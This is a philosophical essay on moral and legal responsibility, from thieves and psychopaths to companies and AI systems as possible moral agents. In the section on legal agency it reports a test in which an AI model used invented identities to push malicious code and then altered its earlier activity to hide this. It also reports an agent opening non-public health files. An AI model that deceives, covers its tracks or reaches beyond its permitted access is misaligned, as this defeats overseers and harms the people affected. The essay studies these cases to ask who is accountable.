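It is less obvious how responsive the process has to be. Suppose a man steals a scarf from a shop although he knows he shouldn't. If responsibility required a process that always led him to act on the strongest reasons, he would not be responsible, and neither would anyone else who knowingly does wrong. But it isn't enough that some reason would have stopped him. A thief who would put the scarf back to avoid a £50 fine but not a £500 one has a faulty grasp of reasons, and we might hesitate to blame him. As *Reasons-Responsiveness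 and Moral Responsibility* explains, Fischer and Ravizza called this "the problem of strange patterns".

Their solution was to separate receptivity, which is the ability to recognise reasons, from reactivity, which is the ability to act on them. They set a higher standard for receptivity. The reasons a person would recognise must form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones, so anyone who sees a £50 fine as a sufficient reason should see a £500 fine as one too. For reactivity, it is enough that the same process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. An ordinary thief might respond like this:

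| Situation | Does he see sufficient reason to leave the scarf? | Does he leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching, as in the actual case | Yes | No |
| The shop belongs to a neighbour who is short of money | Yes | No |
| A police officer is standing beside him | Yes | Yes |

He recognises the reasons in every row, including the moral reason not to steal from a struggling neighbour, and the last row shows that he can act on a reason. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he is therefore responsible for the theft.

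Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity may be too low. Alfred Mele imagined a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it caught fire. He can act on one very strong reason, but that doesn't show he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza need to assume that someone who can react to one reason can react to others, which seems false in this case.

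Addiction raises the same difficulty outside thought experiments. People with addictions usually avoid using drugs when a police officer is beside them, and will often go without in return for a modest payment, which counts against the view of many philosophers that addictive desires are irresistible. Yet many also repeatedly try to stop, succeed for days or weeks, and start again, which would be odd if they were fully in control. Chandra Sripada, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on empirical approaches, suggests that many have distorted impressions, such as that they couldn't cope without the drug, and don't reliably notice or correct them. If he is right, part of the problem lies in recognising reasons, and checking whether someone abstains beside a police officer won't reveal it.

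### What an act shows and what others may demand

Watson distinguished two forms of responsibility in 1996, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it shows what she is like, particularly what she values. She is accountable for it when others may demand that she act differently and respond adversely if she doesn't. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy summarises accountability as a matter of whether it is fair to apply sanctions to her.

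Susan Wolf's story of JoJo shows how someone might meet only the condition of attributability. JoJo's father, a sadistic dictator, brings him up to be a dictator too. JoJo imprisons and tortures people, and he is content to be someone who does this. His cruelty reveals his values, so it is attributable to him. But Wolf argues that his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong, so it may be unfair to hold him responsible, and in Watson's terms he might not be accountable.

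Some philosophers, often called attributionists, think that attributability is enough for blame. They point out that JoJo's victims have every reason to protest at how he treats them, even if he can't understand the protest. This argument is persuasive if blaming someone means only rejecting what he did. But if blame also means demanding that he recognise the wrong and answer for it, we need some reason to think he can do that. Watson argued in 1987 that such a demand makes sense only when addressed to someone who can understand it.

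It is harder to find someone who is accountable for an act that isn't attributable to him. Randy may be an example, since he can fairly be asked to apologise although his forgetting need not show that he cares little about promises. An attributionist could say that the forgetting shows how much the errand mattered to him. Sometimes it does, but people also forget things that matter to them very much.

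The distinction also helps with praise, which has a higher threshold than blame. A small wrong can deserve blame, but merely decent behaviour doesn't usually deserve praise. *Worthy of Praise* argues that praiseworthiness is best understood through attributability, based on what gratitude and esteem presuppose. On this view, Huckleberry Finn can deserve esteem for lying to protect Jim, even though he couldn't have justified the lie, because it shows how much he cares about Jim.

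### Children and psychopaths

A four-year-old who hits her brother usually knows that she is hurting him, and sometimes stops for that reason. She is less able to see why a promise she made yesterday should matter today, and when she is tired she may not act on any of the reasons she recognises. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, she might be responsible for only some of the things she does.

Strawson described the treatment of young children as a compromise between managing them and holding them responsible, one that constantly shifts toward holding them responsible. Parents scold a child partly to train her, but they also ask how she would feel if her brother hit her. By learning to respond to such questions, she becomes able to answer for what she does. Some philosophers justify praise and blame in general by their role in developing this ability. That role is a good reason to scold a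 child gently, but it doesn't show that she already deserves as much blame as an adult.

The psychopath in philosophical examples can say which acts people consider wrong, and may keep to the rules when it suits him, but he feels no guilt and doesn't see other people's suffering as a reason to stop. Many real people with the diagnosis may not fit this description. Strawson would probably have exempted the man in the example from ordinary moral demands, since he counted people "wholly lacking" in moral sense among those we exempt.

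On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it matters whether a psychopath is receptive to moral reasons or only to reasons of self-interest. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy suggests receptivity and reactivity each consist of at least two separate systems. If so, a psychopath who reliably avoids arrest has shown that he can respond to threats, but not that he could have responded to his victim's pain.

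It seems fair to demand that a psychopath obey rules he knows and can follow, and to punish him if he doesn't. Similarly, a colour-blind driver who has learned that the top light means "stop" is to blame if he drives through it. But the driver understands why he ought to stop, whereas the psychopath doesn't understand why he ought to care about his victim. It therefore seems less reasonable to expect remorse from the psychopath, and he can't accept the punishment as something he deserves. His cruelty is still attributable to him, because it clearly shows how little other people matter to him.

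### The cat and the helpful rat

A cat that stalks a pigeon isn't accountable for doing so, because it can't understand a demand to leave the pigeon alone. Nor is it cruel, because stalking, though characteristic of cats, doesn't express a view that pigeons don't matter. An owner who lets the cat out next to a nest can understand such a demand, so people may reasonably blame her.

Other animals seem to act from better motives. In an experiment that Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues published in 2011, rats learned to open a tube in which another rat was trapped. When a second tube held chocolate chips, they typically opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat. Some researchers suspect that rats do this because they want company, not because they care about the other rat's distress.

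Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that if some animals help because another animal is suffering, they are moral subjects, able to act for moral reasons even though they are not responsible for what they do. Followers of Immanuel Kant would object that a motive is moral only if the agent can ask whether she ought to act on it. On their view, sympathy would move an animal that lacks this ability in the same way that hunger does.

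Rowlands replies that reflecting on a motive doesn't by itself give a person control over it, because the reflection is another thing that happens in the person's mind. Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt's higher-order desires. But reflection can still matter for accountability, because it allows people to take part in an exchange of criticism and justification. Jim could have told Huck that Huck had been right to lie, and Huck could have come to agree, but nobody can have that conversation with a rat. Rowlands's category is therefore useful for describing a good motive in an animal without implying that the animal deserves blame when it fails to help.

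### Whether a company can be to blame

Suppose a ferry company's safety officer reports that a door is unsafe. The report reaches the board, which votes to keep the ferry running until the end of the summer, and the door fails. The directors may be to blame as individuals. If Peter French was right that a company's decision rules make it an agent in its own right, the company may be to blame as well.

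The case fits the usual conditions quite well. The company's procedures alerted the people who could act to the danger, and the board could have stopped the ferry. A company can be better than many people at recognising reasons, since it can employ someone to look for them. Fourie cites Virginia Held's view that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, unlike a random collection of people. As the factory example showed, such a procedure can even produce a decision that most members oppose.

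Manuel Velasquez held that real intentions exist only in conscious minds and that companies have only "as if" intentions. He added that people sometimes ascribe intentions to a company just because somebody has decided to treat it as if it had them, which is common in law. A court's power to fine the ferry company therefore doesn't show that the company is a moral agent. But List, as Fourie notes, thinks that a suitably organised collective can be a moral agent without a consciousness of its own.

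The disagreement depends partly on whether a moral agent must be able to feel guilt. The ferry company can admit fault, compensate the victims and change its procedures, but only its members can feel guilty. Anyone who exempts psychopaths because they feel no guilt should therefore exempt companies too, or explain why the two cases differ. The difference may be that a company's members can understand why the passengers' safety matters and build that concern into its procedures, whereas a psychopath is not made up of other people who could do this for him. If this explanation is right, companies can be accountable, but only because their members are moral agents.

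Another practical worry is that individuals will use the company's guilt to avoid blame, and that shareholders who knew nothing about the door will bear the cost of a fine. But blaming the company doesn't require excusing the directors, and investigators can ask separately what each of them knew and could have done.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Cats and four-year-olds can act for reasons, at least in the simplest way. A moral agent must also understand that other people have claims on it and be able to act on that understanding. So a being can be clever and purposeful, as a psychopath may be, and still be a doubtful case of moral agency.

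Being a moral patient requires neither of these abilities, so people can wrong a newborn baby by neglecting her, or a cat by hurting it for fun. Fourie describes a similar distinction in law between legal personhood and legal agency. Children hold rights from birth but generally can't make contracts or answer for their conduct as adults can. For example, a four-year-old can inherit a house but can't sign a contract to sell it.

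Something may also be a moral agent even though no one can wrong it. If a company is a moral agent, for example, it doesn't follow that anyone can wrong it, except by wronging its owners, employees or customers. A company has no experiences, so nothing can hurt it in the way that neglect hurts a baby.

Some philosophers have tied moral standing more closely to moral agency. Kant held that we have direct duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. On that view, a man who tortured a dog would do nothing wrong if it had no effect on his character or on how he treated people. It is much more plausible that he wrongs the dog because of what it feels, whether or not it can be answerable for its own actions.

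## Whether a machine can be a moral or legal agent

Anyone who thinks a company can be to blame, although it feels nothing, has to explain why a machine couldn't be. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that moral agency doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility, so a machine can be a moral agent. They called this idea "mind-less morality".

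### Moral agents without minds

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). A spam filter is interactive when it sorts an incoming message, autonomous when it clears out old messages overnight, and adaptable when it revises its criteria because the user moves a message out of the junk folder. A thermostat is only interactive, since it changes state only when the temperature changes and always follows the same rule.

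Whether a system has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. For example, in the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. It had one box for each position, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to find the machine's move, and after each game added or removed beads according to the result. An observer would see no adaptation in a single game but would see the machine improve over a hundred. If she also looked inside the boxes, she might say that it had been following one fixed rule about beads all along.

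On this account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. To judge it, Floridi and Sanders set a threshold on the observed features. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them doesn't. Suppose an adaptive program controls a pump that gives patients a painkiller, and doctors have decided that no patient should get more than 4 milligrams an hour. If one patient gets 5 milligrams in an hour, the program counts as evil, even if a faulty sensor misled it and it has safely treated thousands of others. We would excuse a nurse who made the same mistake because of a faulty sensor. The doctors also did all the moral thinking when they chose the limit.

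Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They consider the program accountable because it is the source of the harm, so people may modify, disconnect or delete it. They don't consider it responsible, because responsibility requires intentions and the capacity to deserve blame. This is a much weaker use of "accountable" than Gary Watson's, since nobody is demanding that the program justify itself.

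The separation is useful after an accident because the hospital can stop the program before anyone knows which person, if any, was at fault. But hospitals also withdraw faulty pumps without software, and nobody calls those pumps moral agents. The account gives a good reason to watch adaptive software closely, but it doesn't describe anything that could answer for what it did.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf object that the designer's level of abstraction matters more than the user's. They imagine a table that determines what a program does. If the program can't modify its table, it may still surprise its users, but its designer can see that it only follows the table. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible. Even if the program could rewrite the whole table, they think the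 designer would keep strong moral responsibility for it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the program has no responsibility, because more than one party can be fully responsible for the same act, as when someone hires an arsonist and both are fully to blame for the fire.

### Whose intentions a machine carries

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are morally important but are not moral agents, because the intentions behind their behavior belong to people. A speed bump, unlike a rock that has rolled onto the road, slows traffic because an engineer wanted it to. Designers likewise build a computer system to respond in certain ways to users' inputs. Johnson thought we should always consider a system together with its designers and users, and that calling it an independent agent makes it easier to overlook what they did.

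The usual reply to Johnson's argument is that it describes speed bumps better than systems that learn. Engineers who train a model choose the data and the rewards, but training determines how the model behaves, and the result may surprise them. Johnson could answer that they still intended to release a system whose behaviour they couldn't fully foresee. That is true, and it may make them responsible for the consequences, but it doesn't follow that everything the system does carries out an intention of theirs. If an agent deletes a user's photographs to free disk space, and nobody wanted or expected this, then either the intention was the agent's own or there was no intention, and Johnson's argument doesn't establish which.

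Brey (2014) offers a way to discuss such cases without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. In Brey's "structural ethics", any part of a network of people and things that has moral implications is a moral factor. The speed bump and the agent that deleted the photographs are both moral factors. We can then ask what each factor contributed to the loss and how to change it, and consider blame separately. Brey allows that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects them to still lack important features of full moral agents.

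### The argument from consciousness

Some philosophers think machines can't be moral agents because they aren't conscious. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Himma argued that a moral agent needs several abilities that each seem to presuppose consciousness. One is the ability to recognize which facts make a moral rule apply, such as the fact that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head. He added that it seems irrational to praise or censure something that isn't conscious.

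In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argued that a moral agent must be able to feel. She compared algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like people but have no experiences. In her view, neither could be a moral agent, because one must know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. For an algorithm that feels nothing, "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

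Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, one must understand why one's acts matter to those they affect.
3. Only a being with feelings can understand this.
4. AI systems have no feelings.
5. Therefore AI systems are not moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders reject the opening premise because they require only that an agent's actions can cause good or evil. But Himma and Véliz are asking a different question, which is what could deserve praise or blame. A pump that delivers the right dose does good without deserving praise for it.

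Acting for a moral reason also may not require much understanding. A trainee nurse may ask patients for consent because a senior colleague has told her that it matters, before she sees why. A defender of the argument can reply that the trainee knows in general that people can be hurt or humiliated, and that this is why she trusts her colleague's advice. The reply is plausible, but it requires only a general understanding and leaves open whether a system without feelings could have that.

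People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm, which tests the claim that a machine that feels nothing couldn't understand this. Véliz could answer that these people have been sad, frightened or lonely, and can work out from this roughly what pain must be like. So understanding other people's suffering doesn't require having suffered in the same way, but it may still require having felt something.

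Functionalists would deny even that. They hold that a system understands cruelty if it can recognise cruelty in unfamiliar cases, explain what is wrong with it and give that due weight when deciding what to do. Someone who agrees with Véliz will say that a system could do all this and not care. The two sides disagree about whether caring is a feeling or a way of being guided by other people's interests. No experiment on a machine's behaviour would settle this, because a zombie by definition behaves just as we do.

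For the same reason, it is hard to be certain that AI systems have no feelings. A language model's statements about whether it has feelings are weak evidence either way, because the text used to train it contains many human statements of feeling, and developers can train it to say it feels nothing. Most people who use the argument treat the absence of feelings as the safe assumption. That may be reasonable, but their conclusion is then no more certain than the assumption.

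### Moral agency without consciousness

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) rejects the argument and holds that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, meaning having experiences at all. She imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who speaks English, deals with people and affects things in the world. Philosophers have to decide whether TJ is a moral agent before anyone lets TJ loose in society. Semler asks whether it would matter if TJ's brain were made of gummy worms, or if someone had designed TJ in a laboratory. Because intuitions about such a case vary, she proposes to list the capacities that moral agency requires and define them by what they do.

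Semler also distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do something morally wrong, while a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for doing it. A four-year-old who hits her brother may be a deontic moral agent but not yet a responsible one, because what she did was wrong but she isn't fully to blame for it. A gust of wind that destroys a house is neither type of agent. The distinction lets us describe a being that breaks moral requirements without being responsible for doing so.

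Semler nevertheless concludes that existing AI systems are neither type. She argues that language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning lack mental states, both on interpretationist views, such as Dennett's, and on views that require inner representations. Without mental states, they can't act intentionally. She argues that they also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, or have at most minimal amounts of the competence that moral agency requires. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and later systems might do better on some of these points. Her view that machines could be moral agents in principle doesn't depend on how any particular system performs.

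Semler also argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even if their outputs are reliable, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide which patient gets the last bed, and it always picks the patient a wise doctor would have picked. On Semler's view, the delegation is still wrong because nobody has acted for the reasons that made the choice right. One might reply that the hospital acted for moral reasons when it chose a reliable program. That reply seems fair if the managers understand how the program ranks patients, but much less so if they only know that it is usually right.

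Semler also thinks that an artificial moral agent without consciousness could not play every role in the moral community, so her view keeps some of the appeal of the argument from consciousness. For example, a woman whose brother died because of such an agent's decision might want it to feel remorse. An agent that can't feel anything can't give her that, even if it admits that it did wrong and changes its conduct.

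Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar position from a different starting point. They distinguish basic agency, which is goal-directed action that responds to the environment, from autonomous and moral agency. They take the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from Floridi and Sanders but interpret them more strictly, using a bacterium as their model. In their view, AI systems lack even basic agency because they work within the rigid limits of objectives people set, and language models can't learn from experience as they go.

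This is the least convincing part of their paper. A language model agent that gets an error message usually tries something else, and it can store notes for later tasks. *E. coli* is also an awkward example, since an individual cell may not learn from its mistakes either. Their argument would be stronger if they based it on what the bacterium has at stake, as Barandiaran and colleagues do.

Their account of autonomous agency is more useful. A self-driving car is autonomous in a thin sense, because it can find its way without a driver. Full autonomy also requires setting one's own goals, having a real choice and being able to revise one's values. Following Joseph Raz, they give the example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too meagre for us to say that he directs his own life. An autonomous person's values must also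 be her own, and not the product of manipulation or oppression. Formosa and colleagues say that AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because others have imposed values on them that they can't critically revise.

We don't usually say that people who grew up under oppression aren't agents, or that they can't do wrong. We may blame them less, and we hope that they will come to question what others taught them. Comparing a model to them suggests that its imposed values might count as an excuse, but the argument against its autonomy has to rest mostly on its inability to revise those values.

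A moral agent must also be able to guide its actions by moral requirements. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out that future systems could achieve a limited form of moral agency without consciousness, through a hybrid approach to ethical decisions, which in machine ethics usually means combining explicit moral rules with learning from examples. They also hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients. If both claims are right, such a machine could wrong people even though it could not be wronged itself.

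### Free will in a machine

Responsibility seems to require free will, and people often assume that no machine could have it. List argues that a machine could. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
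- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The condition about alternatives seems to exclude any computer that runs a deterministic program, because the state of the computer settles what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a delivery robot can be in any of four detailed states, and its program takes it from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to state 4:

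$$1 \to 3 \qquad\qquad 2 \to 4$$

At this level the robot has no alternatives. But a description of the robot as an agent mentions only its goals and what it knows, and might treat states 1 and 2 as the same state, "waiting at the fork with a parcel". State 3 is "has gone left" and state 4 is "has gone right". Given only that the robot is waiting at the fork with a parcel, it could go either way. List says these alternatives are the ones that matter for free will, in people as well as in machines, provided that the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent making choices.

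A shuffled pack of cards also has many possible orders if we ignore the details, and it doesn't choose any of them. This isn't a counterexample, because a pack of cards isn't best explained as an agent and so fails the condition of intentional agency. A harder objection is that a robot in state 1 was always going to turn left, whatever we leave out of our description of it. Anyone who thinks that determinism rules out free will in people will say the same about robots. List has shown that this objection applies to machines no more than to people, which is enough for his argument about AI.

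An agent can have alternatives and still be predictable. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it. He also rejects the view that Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other", made a free choice without alternatives. Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

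A system has causal control over an action if it wouldn't have acted that way without a certain intention, and would still have acted that way with the same intention in other similar circumstances. When a committee member raises her hand to vote, her intention meets both conditions, but the exact state of her neurons doesn't, because slightly different neural activity would also have raised her hand. To show that a language model agent has causal control, researchers would have to find states that play the same role as her intention, so that changing what the agent is trying to do reliably changes what it does.

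List excludes thermostats and simple chess programs because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. He thinks more complex AI systems may qualify, at least while carrying out a task. He compares a system that does nothing until someone gives it an instruction to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant. He also thinks free will comes in degrees, and he doesn't claim that any current system has it.

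List's three conditions for free will leave out much of what responsibility requires. They don't include consciousness, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, or, more importantly, the capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably meet all three conditions, but List doesn't think they are responsible for what they do, because they largely lack this capacity. The causal control he requires is also weaker than the control Fischer and Ravizza require, which includes the ability to recognise moral reasons. A trading program whose goals caused it to ruin a pension fund could satisfy List's conditions without being able to understand why harming pensioners is wrong. So even if he is right about free will, a machine would need more than free will to be responsible for what it does.

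### The responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, ascribing responsibility establishes a link between a person or group and whoever their actions affect. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can break this link. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps changing its own behaviour in use, they can no longer predict it, so it seems unfair to blame them, but it doesn't make sense to blame the machine either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

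Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't choose this target. Sparrow thought punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. He compared it to a child soldier, who makes his own decisions in battle but isn't responsible for them as an adult would be. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

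One reply is that people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly what will happen. If a man lets a dog he can't control loose in a playground, he is to blame when it bites a child, even though he couldn't have predicted which child or when. The officer in Sparrow's example similarly knew that the aircraft might attack people it shouldn't. This reply closes the gap whenever someone could have foreseen the kind of harm and failed to take reasonable care. Where everyone took reasonable care, we might call the harm an accident, as we do when a well-maintained bridge collapses in a freak storm.

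Semler's distinction suggests why that may not be enough. If a machine could be a deontic moral agent without being a responsible one, it could, unlike a storm, do something wrong for which nobody was responsible. Its victims would have a complaint but no one to address it to. She describes such cases as genuine responsibility gaps.

The problem also arises in ordinary office work. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents since 2023 and identified responsibility as one of the papers' eight main themes. In their example, an agent adding a feature to a program also settles how long the feature keeps users' data and whether people who rely on screen readers can use it. A developer then approves the whole change, and no person may have made these choices deliberately. Cheong and colleagues recommend that teams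 decide which choices an agent must refer to a human, keep each change small enough to review properly, and record who approved what.

These measures suggest that some responsibility gaps result from how people organise their work. If a developer has ten minutes to approve thousands of lines of code, it would be unfair to blame her alone for missing a bad choice, and her managers may be more at fault. A record of her approval doesn't help much unless she had time to read the code.

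In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued that the debate over whether machines are moral agents had become unproductive because the two sides start from different conceptions of moral agency. They proposed asking instead how far, and in what way, we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. For example, a hospital could ask whether it should let a program break bad news to patients, or whether staff should ever say "the system decided".

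This lets people make decisions without first agreeing on whether moral agency requires consciousness. But they still have to ask about capacities, because some practices work only if the participants have certain abilities. There is no point in demanding an apology from a program that can't understand what it did, or in threatening to fine one that has no money and doesn't care. Behdadi and Munthe could accept this, since it only means asking which capacities each practice needs, rather than asking about moral agency in general.

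### Legal persons and legal agents

The law has long had to decide how to treat beings that are not moral agents. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the ability to hold rights, from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. A four-year-old who can inherit a house but can't sell it is a legal person without full legal agency. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but the river can't perform legal acts itself, so two people act on its behalf.

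Fourie classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its bearer (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations:

| Nature | Mode | Bearer | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who breaks a promise | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A company that can sue | Conventional |
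| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation to blame for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A company to blame for a disaster | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system liable for damage | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system to blame for damage | Controversial |

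The main advantage of this scheme is that we can ask whether an AI system could be a legal agent without assuming it is a moral one. However, it classifies AI systems as individuals, and it isn't always clear how to count them. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model on a shared task, a court would have to decide whether it was dealing with one agent, a thousand agents or a collective.

Fourie takes the question seriously because of recent incidents. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the company had not yet released. While pursuing the goal of a cyber-security exercise, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software and used several invented identities to try to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats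 this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed into a system but which help it achieve the goals it has. If a system persistently pursues such goals in ways that are hard to detect, it may be impossible to trace its actions to any particular human decision.

Fourie therefore suggests that we might consider giving sufficiently capable systems some form of legal agency, while keeping developers, owners and deployers responsible. Keeping them responsible is important because, if the law made a system liable in place of its developer, a company could assign its riskiest work to a system with no assets, and its victims would get nothing. But if the company remains fully liable, it is hard to see what victims gain from being able to sue the system too. Fourie acknowledges that deciding how such a system could bear duties, and what should happen if it broke them, would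 probably be harder than recognising it as a legal agent.

No major legal system appears to treat AI systems as legal persons, and some legislatures have ruled it out. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the people and organisations that develop or use AI systems, not on the systems themselves.

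Software can nevertheless change people's legal position. Under a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person reviewed its terms. If the agent in the Lyon example had bought a ticket instead of just adding the train to a calendar, the user would have owed the money. The law treats what the software does as the user's act, so courts don't have to decide whether the software is an agent in any philosophical sense.

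In a case that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, a Canadian airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, and he sued. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to compensate him, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

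A more serious case arose in 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. For Floridi and Sanders, the agent would be accountable because it opened the files, and OpenAI could modify it or shut it down. But it was OpenAI that had to answer for the incident, at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Questioning the agent would have been little use, because a model's account of its own reasons may leave out what actually led to its output, and the agent couldn't have made commitments on OpenAI's behalf. The company could explain how it had trained and supervised the agent, promise changes, and suffer consequences if it broke its promises.

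So legislators found someone to answer for the agent without deciding whether it was a moral agent or had intended anything. But answering questions at a hearing doesn't establish that a company broke the law, or that any of its employees could have foreseen what the agent would do. Finding someone to answer was also easier because the agent was OpenAI's own. If one company had trained the model, another had built the agent and a private user had given it the task, the legislators would first have had to work out whom to call.

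## How the kinds of agency are related

A cat or a company counts as an agent on some conceptions and not on others. Philosophers disagree about how these conceptions are related. The conceptions might describe successive levels of one ability, where each level requires everything the lower levels do. They might describe different things that happen to share a name. Or agency might have several dimensions, so that one system has more of it than another in some respects and less in others.

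### Agency as a ladder

Jeff Sebo describes three ascending levels of agency. Minimal agents pursue goals, intentional agents have beliefs and desires, and rational agents revise their beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Facal reports that Sebo ties moral status and responsibility more closely to the two higher levels. Sebo therefore advises people to ask which capacities matter for their question instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

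The higher levels of agency seem to depend on the lower ones. Nobody can reject a desire without having one, and a desire that never affected what its owner tried to do would hardly be a desire. But this ordering works only if the lowest level is the pursuit of goals rather than self-maintenance, because an agent can deliberate without maintaining itself. A company formed to build a single bridge can compare designs, order a survey of the riverbed and reject the cheapest plan because it is unsafe, yet it has no metabolism and isn't trying to keep itself in existence. Likewise, a language model agent can give a reason for choosing the later train to Lyon while doing nothing to keep itself running.

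Someone who thinks the other kinds of agency depend on self-maintenance could reply that the company's directors do its deliberating, and that they are alive. That is a fair reply about the company. For the language model agent, they would have to say that it only imitates deliberation, and they would need a reason other than its lack of a metabolism, because the example was meant to test whether metabolism matters.

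Even with goal pursuit as the bottom level, language model agents are a hard case for the ladder, because it is unclear whether they have the beliefs and desires that make up the middle level. If Hattiangadi is right that language models have neither, an agent that writes "the later train would be better" isn't weighing its desires. The ladder would still hold, but we couldn't reliably infer the middle level from outward signs of the top one. We can safely assume that a child who explains why she gave back a toy has desires about toys, but people still disagree about whether a language model that gives such explanations has any desires.

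The ladder is more convincing as a history of animals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that the earliest agents had to solve the problems of surviving and reproducing, and that intelligence and agency then developed together. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. They worry that calling language models agents places them on the same path. But machines needn't acquire these abilities in the same order as animals did. Developers had fluent language models before models that could carry out long tasks with tools.

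### Agency as several separate kinds

The kinds of agency might be different things that share a name, just as "jade" refers to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi to treat artificial agency as distinct from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intentionality. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people who study animals and groups have developed their own notions of agency because the one philosophers drew from human action didn't fit. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University pointed out at the 2026 symposium that discussions of human agency tend to concern self-determination, whereas discussions of AI agency tend to concern alignment, control and governance.

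The kinds of agency may still have something in common despite these differences. A protein steers *E. coli* and votes steer a company, but things that work by different mechanisms can still be of one kind, as spring-driven and battery-powered clocks are. There is also some evidence of a common core. Experimenters tested rats with sugar pellets and a language model with a key in much the same way, by changing what an action was good for and watching whether the behaviour changed. It would be odd for the same kind of test to work on both if animal and artificial agency were unrelated.

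The separate-kinds view seems right about some pairs, however, such as biological and moral agency. A bacterium has biological agency but not moral agency. If the bridge company can be to blame for a collapse, it has moral agency but not biological agency. Neither conception contains the other, although both may involve pursuing goals.

### Agency without intelligence, or intelligence without agency

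Floridi and Barandiaran describe AI in opposite terms. In 2023, Floridi wrote that with systems such as ChatGPT, people have "liberated agency from intelligence". At the 2026 symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. But they use "agency" and "intelligence" differently, roughly as follows.

| | Floridi | Barandiaran |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting successfully | Maintaining oneself, with norms of one's own |
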